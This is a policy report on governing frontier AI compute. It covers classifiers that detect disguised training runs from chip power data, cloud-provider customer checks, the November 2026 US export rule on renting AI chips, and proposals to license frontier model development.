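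Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Some disguises slowed the AI training down, some mixed it with inference, and others imitated cryptocurrency mining. To measure how well the classifier handled new disguises, they left one family of disguises out of its training data at a time and tested it on that family. It averaged 95% on these families, and at least 99.6% on those that spread AI training over several chips. The worst result was 43%, against an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

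Detection works this well because training takes more computation than inference. Both process the text by running forwards through the model, but training also runs backwards through it to find out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. A customer can spread out that energy use or hide it among other jobs, but can't avoid it.

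The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. The multi-chip results suggest that larger runs are easier to spot because the chips have to exchange so much data, but tests on eight chips can't confirm this.

The results also assume that the provider can trust the readings, which is reasonable when it controls the server's operating system. But some customers rent "bare metal" servers and install all the software themselves. A dishonest customer could then send back false readings, though the provider would still control the network and the power supply.

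Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much a chip's power supply alone reveals about its workload. They clamped a current probe around the cables feeding a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising the workload, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A classifier that hadn't been trained on the disguise being tested still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time.

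The fourth disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of cases when brief LoRA updates were hidden among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's worst result also came from disguised LoRA. People use LoRA to adapt an existing model, so this weakness matters more for catching someone who is modifying a downloaded model than for catching someone who is training a new frontier model.

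Newer work is closer to what a provider would need. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training from the power draw of a whole data centre, though it uses simulated power data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks whether the current supplied to a chip is consistent with the workload the customer declared.

A classifier is more useful for checking what customers declare than for searching for training in general. Most large customers that train models do so openly, and a 3% error rate would wrongly flag about 30 of every 1,000 customers who are doing something else. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the provider first identify the customers with enough chips to matter, then ask what they are running, and investigate only where the signals don't match the answer. These signals don't identify the customer, so they can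 expose a firm that rents chips for weather forecasting and trains a language model, but not a front company that truthfully says it is training one.

### The American rule that stalled

The US came close to requiring some of these checks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using American servers in their attacks. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide control over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

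In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners. They would also have had to report large training runs by foreign customers. The government could have told a provider to restrict a foreign customer, or a whole country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. However, the government couldn't have stopped a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse the model later, and developers in the US would have faced no identity checks.

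Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity checks had no compute threshold. They would have applied to a foreign shop renting one small server as well as to a laboratory renting thousands of chips. Critics argued that checking everyone would do little against cyberattacks, harm privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues report these criticisms, citing a 2023 report by a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications. The first criticism is persuasive, since a hacker can use a stolen account. All three are much weaker against a rule limited to customers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with a light check for everyone and a full one above the threshold.

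The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for requiring reports of training runs, but Trump's own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, stayed in place. When the government acted on rented chips in November 2026, it used export-control law instead.

### How well does it work for banks?

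Banks have been checking who their customers are for decades, and the evidence on their results is discouraging. Criminals often hide behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do no real business. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to find out who those clients are. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms comply. Posing as consultants who wanted a company and some secrecy, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the messages so that some senders looked harmless and others seemed likely to be corrupt or to be financing terrorism.

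In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the US and Britain. Mentioning the rules in the email made no difference. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made firms less likely to ask for documents.

The researchers measured replies to emails and didn't form the companies, so some firms may have asked for documents later. The firms weren't banks, but they sell what a barred developer would need, a company with genuine papers. The finding about extra money is also worrying because a frontier training run could be worth $350 million to the provider. Still, mentioning penalties in an email is much weaker than imposing a fine, and a fine did change what American banks reported in the 1980s.

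Studies of how much criminal money is intercepted are even less encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In a 2020 paper in *Policy Design and Practice*, Ronald Pol estimated that anti-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and found that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the sums recovered. These percentages are rough because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money. They also leave out deterrence, since seizure figures don't count cash that criminals keep out of banks for fear of being caught.

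Compute providers have far fewer customers to investigate than banks do. A bank has to find a few bad payments among millions of customers, whereas Heim and Egan expected fewer than a dozen developers to train at the scale they had in mind. A provider or a government can therefore spend weeks on each developer. But providers have less room for error, because there may be only one dangerous training run to catch, while a single missed criminal payment does limited harm.

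### Splitting a run and hiding the owner

A developer could split a training run between cloud providers, much as bank customers learned to split large deposits into small ones. Training at several data centres at once is awkward because the chips need fast links to each other, so it is easier to use the data centres in turn. For example, the developer could train for three weeks with one provider, save the weights, and then move only that file to another provider and carry on.

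Heim and colleagues reply that providers could watch the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. A firm that rents 48,000 chips for ten days has used only a sixth of the threshold, but it is plainly capable of a frontier run. They also point out that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers, and in 2024 few companies had enough chips to be one of them. This is right for a tenfold jump, but a developer who needs only twice the threshold's compute could divide the run among three providers. Each new neocloud with a large cluster also makes it easier to find enough providers.

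Providers could catch more customers who split their runs between companies by sharing information. One method, private set intersection, lets two companies find the customers that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Each provider would enter the customers nearing the threshold, and a match would show that a customer was using a lot of compute with both. Competitors that share customer information risk breaking US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what the law allows. They add that providers could instead report only to the government. They also want figures every six months on how much compute each region is renting below the threshold, since a sudden rise might mean that developers there had started splitting their runs.

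Matching fails if the developer uses a different company for each provider. Comparing beneficial owners would work better than comparing company names, but a developer can also pay people to pose as the owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that all of a provider's customers may be working for one actor. Regulators would then need to know about every substantial piece of training, whoever had rented the chips. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect split runs if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. The new classifiers make it more realistic for providers to do this, though someone would still have to work out which pieces belonged to the same model.

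Egan and Heim pointed to a US law as a defence against shell companies. From January 2024, it required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. That defence became much weaker in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US, so an American front company no longer has to report its owners.

Their other suggestion, that government investigators look into the customers themselves, has held up better. It's hard to fake the engineers, investors and bank records of a business that can spend $350 million on chips. According to Heim and Egan, even an order of just over 512 AI chips usually required negotiation in 2023, which gave the provider a chance to ask questions. Someone renting a few dozen chips to run a downloaded model would get no such attention.

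Customers can also avoid these checks by going to a provider in another country. Banks faced the same problem, and governments responded in 1989 by creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Heim and colleagues propose a similar body for compute. They also suggest that the US and its allies could sell the most advanced chips only to countries that adopt the checks. They concede that this could badly hurt American chip companies and would work only while the US and its partners stay ahead in chips. Governments agree much less about the dangers of AI than about terrorism and organised crime, so some may prefer to attract data centres with looser checks.

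## When does exporting AI chips or renting them out need a government licence?

The United States has legal power over advanced AI chips abroad, even though it can't make a data centre in Malaysia check its customers as a bank does. American companies design the best chips, and US export law still applies to them after they leave the country. The government has used this power since 2022 to decide who may buy advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 to decide who may rent them.

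An exporter now needs a licence from BIS to sell advanced AI chips to any of several dozen listed countries. It also needs one to sell them, anywhere in the world, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. Its 22 members include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls firms based in or owned from these places "covered companies". The newest requirement is a licence for sales to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to covered companies.

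### From buying to renting

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the second rule added a limit on performance density, so that buyers couldn't get the same computing power from more, smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries. Applications for the embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and most others a presumption of approval.

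The 2023 rule also required a licence to send chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, so a Chinese company needed one even to order chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But this requirement didn't mention renting, which BIS had placed outside its rules in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies rented chips abroad instead, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of AI chips.

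In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for AI chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Customers in 18 allied countries could buy as many chips as they liked, unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. Embargoed countries could expect to be refused a licence. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 chips, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A government that made security commitments to the US could get up to twice as much.

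The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the allied countries. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that the control extended to models trained abroad in facilities that relied on controlled American chips. The control on weights supported the limits on chips, which do little to keep a capability from a country that can import the finished model.

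Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS published guidance in its place. BIS treated the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, and said that a foreign firm doing such work could be added to the Entity List.

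BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule in its regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Removing the rule ended the country groups, the allocations and the control on model weights. A developer may therefore need a licence to send a Chinese company 1,000 chips but not to send it the weights of a frontier model, unless another control applies, such as those on weapons-related uses.

### The rule of November 2026

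The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

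The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides applications case by case. The licence exceptions that cover many other exports don't apply.

According to WilmerHale, the count combines the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would then exceed the limit together, though each would be far below it alone. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, with 500 in each, if a network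 lets the buildings work as one system.

An older control, section 744.23, sets a different test. BIS reads it as requiring a licence if a covered company will be the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power. Suppose an American supplier wants to sell H100 chips to a new data centre in Norway. Five possible plans show how the two tests differ.

| What the data centre plans to do | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the data centre? |
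|---|---|---|
| Buy 20,000 chips and rent 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes (15.8 million): licence | No |
| Buy 1,000 chips and rent 600 to a Chinese company | No (9.5 million) | Yes (60%): licence |
| Buy 20,000 chips and rent 600 to a Chinese company | No | No |
| Buy 20,000 chips and rent 1,000 to a Singapore company that trains a model for a Chinese one | Yes: licence | No |
| Buy 20,000 chips and rent 1,000 to a Chinese shop, only to recommend products | Yes, but exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS | No |

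The exemption in the last row is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. It doesn't cover a system that generates anything new, and the customer may not use the chips for other work.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each, exceed the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be enough, as would four racks of its GB300 system.

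TPP measures speed, so the amount of training depends on how long the customer keeps the chips and how well it uses them. Real training runs often reach around 40% of peak speed. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the calculation is:

758 chips × 989.5 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, which it finished training in 2022, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 758 chips would do about 12% of that in 90 days and all of it in a little over two years. A customer that trained with 8-bit numbers could cut that time by up to half, because an H100 processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

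The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale calls it "notably low" and notes that under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. One reason to set the limit low is that better training methods get more from each operation. Another is that a customer can do a lot of harm without training a model from scratch. If one copy of a finished model runs on a few dozen chips, 758 chips can run perhaps 20 copies, and section 744.24 does not distinguish between training a model and running one.

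The limit is also too high for a small business to cross by accident. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used in 2023, renting 758 chips year-round costs about $33 million. The companies it unfairly affects are more likely to be large Chinese firms with ordinary uses for AI, such as a carmaker or a bank with foreign branches.

A developer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres. With 7,000 chips, it could match GPT-4's training compute in under three months if it got them to work together over long distances. Connecting the sites that closely might turn them into "linked data centers", but each operator would know only about its own 700 chips, so a supplier that asked any one of them for its records would find nothing wrong.

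### What the seller has to find out

Section 744.24 applies only to a seller with "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Because a seller might avoid asking questions so as not to know, BIS has tried to prevent this by expecting sellers to collect evidence of the data centre's KYC checks and be able to produce it on request. A server maker therefore has to know who its customer's customers are, and sometimes which companies those customers work for.

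If the data centre won't or can't supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. If a Thai data centre says that its contracts forbid it to name its tenants, for example, its supplier must resolve the doubt in some other way, apply for a licence or give up the sale. The presumption puts pressure on data centres that keep poor records or none. It doesn't help when a data centre keeps convincing false records or has been deceived by a front company, because the seller then gets all the information it asked for and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

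The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spinning off its foreign business. It is unclear exactly which companies the rule covers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the limit applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, but adds that BIS seems to consider control as well as ownership when identifying the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule more broadly, as covering any entity that people or companies in those countries own or control.

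The difference matters for a Singapore start-up that is 30% owned by a Chinese investor. A bank would list a person with that stake as a beneficial owner, while Anthropic's majority-ownership rule would not bar the start-up. Under section 744.24, the answer may depend on whether the investor controls the company, perhaps through a budget veto or a board seat, which a data centre can't determine from a register of shareholders.

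### Chips that are already abroad

The rule also applies to chips already delivered. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local hospitals and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips haven't moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. The data centre has to apply for the licence, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers must warn their customers about this requirement when they deliver chips without a licence.

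Building American chips into a foreign server doesn't remove the licence requirement either. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company can't rely on that exemption if it knows of the restricted use.

Data centres that were already renting out this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Applying by then isn't enough, and BIS may refuse. The penalty for carrying on without a licence is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that such data centres will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that they would lose access to new chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that these licences would exempt them from. An operator with no plans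 to buy more American chips might decide to ignore the deadline, though few data centres that want to stay competitive could do so.

### Countries where every large buyer needs a licence

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use, because the US government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. BIS weighs national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. It can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department may also respond with import restrictions when governments tolerate evasion.

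Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The 2023 rule already required licences for exports to the UAE, which may be why the other law firms don't count it as new.

Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report includes, such as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP. So Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud has to apply for one. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to Chinese companies.

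The rule also addresses Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made in factories outside China. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips for any designer that isn't approved or authorised. This also affects designers outside China. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

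### Can BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. Someone in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of calculations. BIS reasoned this way in its advice in 2009 and 2014. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled chips when it poses a serious risk. The House of Representatives passed the bill (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it hasn't become law. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

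BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency's best argument is that section 744.24 requires a licence for the shipment of a chip, based on what the recipient will do with it, and not for the rental itself. Export law has long restricted shipments because of their intended use. An agency may also ask for clearer powers simply to avoid a lawsuit.

This argument is convincing for new sales. It is weaker when the Thai data centre rents chips it already owns to a new tenant, because the chips don't cross a border or change owner and the data centre is only providing a new service. It is weakest when a data centre must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving an existing customer. A court could therefore uphold the seller's duties but strike down the operator's.

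### Was renting already illegal?

BIS presented the test of more than half a data centre's computing power as part of the existing rule. It said that the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" in an embargoed country "is not, and has never been" limited to chips addressed to a company there. On this reading, anyone who shipped chips after 2023 to a data centre that mainly served a Chinese customer may have broken the law. BIS advises violators to report themselves.

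The word "for" can have that meaning. If a Chinese company will use nearly all of a data centre's chips for years, it is natural to say that the supplier shipped them for that company. But a 2023 summary published by Mondaq explained similar wording as a way to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. In a May 2025 statement, BIS also described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign. That description would be oddly mild if BIS thought this was already illegal, although the statement also covered customers who used less than half of a data centre.

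The law firm Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past deployments are contestable, and a company that relied on BIS's published advice has a good defence. Reporting itself would still give the government evidence of a violation that a court might not recognise, but if it stays silent it may lose the leniency BIS usually shows to companies that come forward.

### Chips inside the United States

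The new rule, section 744.24, does not apply when a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips in Texas, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and those chips have not left the US. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 but never finalised would have covered this case. A data centre in Malaysia must therefore be ready to show its American supplier who owns its customers, but export law does not require this of a data centre in Texas.

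The gap is somewhat less serious because American authorities can search a data centre in Texas, demand its records or order it to cut off a customer, none of which they can do directly in Malaysia. But somebody first has to notice a problem, and without identity checks the customer may appear to be an ordinary American company. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap if courts read its power over remote access as covering foreign users of chips in the US.

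### Can BIS enforce the rule?

The rule leaves most of the daily work to sellers. This could work well at the top of the supply chain, where Nvidia and a few server makers account for most sales and have much to lose from a ban or a fine. It works less well further down, where distributors and small server companies resell chips to data centres that BIS has never visited. BIS will have to decide which files to demand and whether to believe them, while also handling licence applications from five more countries and from every data centre facing the February deadline.

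BIS may not be enthusiastic about the task, either. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed it to issue the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The Commerce Department's recent record gives some grounds for concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after Megaspeed had become a political scandal.

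The effect of a licence requirement also depends on how readily the government grants licences. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 for H200-class chips, set out in a Federal Register notice, limits China and Macau to half the volume of each product sold to American customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If Tencent's were all H200s, it had permission to buy about 200 times the number of chips that now triggers the rule on renting. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped selling H200s to China. The approvals still show that the same department can allow large sales while strictly controlling rentals.

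### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in the House, follows the procedure for large foreign arms sales. In its original form, it would require the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China and other countries of concern. Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale the president wanted. The notice might therefore matter more than the power to block.

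The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but it divided Republicans outside the committee. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would limit the president's authority, while Mast dismissed such criticism as Nvidia's lobbying, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Nvidia and AMD argued that overly broad limits would speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Politico reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

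A newer, stricter version of the bill would forbid sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent, but three days later Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, gave its length as at least 18 months. The White House also added provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Congress passes these provisions, they may largely end the dispute over BIS's authority to regulate renting, at least for future cases.

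Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version already included the bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final text, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published that text, Congress had not voted on it, and the White House could still ask for changes. A year earlier, White House opposition had helped to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence act after the Senate had passed it.

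## Should developing or releasing a frontier model require a licence?

An American company may need a government licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, but it needs none to train a frontier model on the same chips at home or to release that model. A developer licence would close that gap, and the idea had influential early support. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for regulating AI by prior approval, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime. Legislators in Europe and the US have since passed several laws on frontier models, but these mostly require developers to disclose and manage risks rather than wait for approval.

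### How a licence would work

The basic design comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Under it, a developer would need a development licence before training a model and a deployment licence before releasing it widely.

Suppose a company plans a very large training run. To get a development licence, it might have to show that it can protect the weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks of the run. Once the model was finished, the company would apply for a deployment licence. It would test whether the model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and whether the model reliably does what its developer intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the company had to add, or whether it could release the model at all.

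A deployment licence alone would come too late to prevent some dangers. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer's staff often use it for months before the public does. Some developers may never release their best model and instead sell only what it produces.

Rowan would keep its licence only while it met the standards. If someone discovered a new dangerous capability after release, Rowan would have to repeat its assessment and update its safeguards, and the regulator could revoke its licence if it refused. Revocation would come too late if Rowan had already published the model's weights. If Rowan hosted the model instead, the regulator might still hesitate to revoke the licence once thousands of businesses depended on the model.

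Anderljung and colleagues don't say which agency should decide. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework with an independent oversight body that could audit applicants and whose staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, a licence would depend on risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition as well as models like GPT-4, so a small firm selling face-matching software could also have needed a licence.

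In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Energy Department would test models above a compute threshold, and developers couldn't release them until they met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This would have much the same effect as a licence, though the bill doesn't use that word for its main requirement. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for ignoring the programme at at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress hasn't passed it.

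### Compute, capability or company size

A licensing law must define who needs a licence. A compute threshold is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can calculate a training run's total FLOP before starting it. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the law would not cover a new model trained with that amount. Training budgets also grow, so the same threshold would cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

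Regulators can correct for this only if the law lets them move the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold, and can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new Commerce Department official to consider algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but allows that official only to raise it. Raising it would spare ordinary models from needless rules, but would do nothing about a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

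A capability test avoids the problem by measuring what the model can do. But nobody can run the test until the model is at least partly trained, so regulators can't use it to decide who needs permission to start training. It also rewards careless testing, since a developer won't find a dangerous capability it doesn't look for.

Capabilities are also hard to define in law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Act's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and gaining unauthorised access to secured systems. GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, arguably meets the second criterion.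 *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks whether proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, would make it illegal for a developer to use a coding agent to improve its training software.

The third possible trigger is company size. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has trained a model above the compute threshold and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The office of Representative Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, says that linking the rules to spending leaves smaller innovators free to build.

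Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would not count as large. It would still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it would not be subject to the audits. Anthropic's June 2026 framework avoids this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

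The triggers work better together. Compute could decide which developers must run tests, and the results could decide which models need approval before release.

### What legislators have chosen instead

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model above its threshold to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval, but the Commission can later fine the developer or require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

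California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and requires a public report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but adds registration and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists all three state laws as examples of what the ban targets.

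The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, is weaker than any of these. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, as largely voluntary.

One part of the FRONTIER Act is closer to registration than to licensing. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement with the Commerce Department and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and the department would accept it without assessing the model.

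The bill relies on outside reviewers to judge safety. An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could easily pass that audit, so very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to assess whether the framework was good enough. These organisations would report at least every six months and would need a government licence themselves, which they could lose if the models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

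| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of the developer | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish framework and model reports, report incidents | No specific power |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California, plus registration | No specific power |
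| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None that is enforceable | None |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Register, publish, undergo audits, report incidents | Temporary emergency orders |
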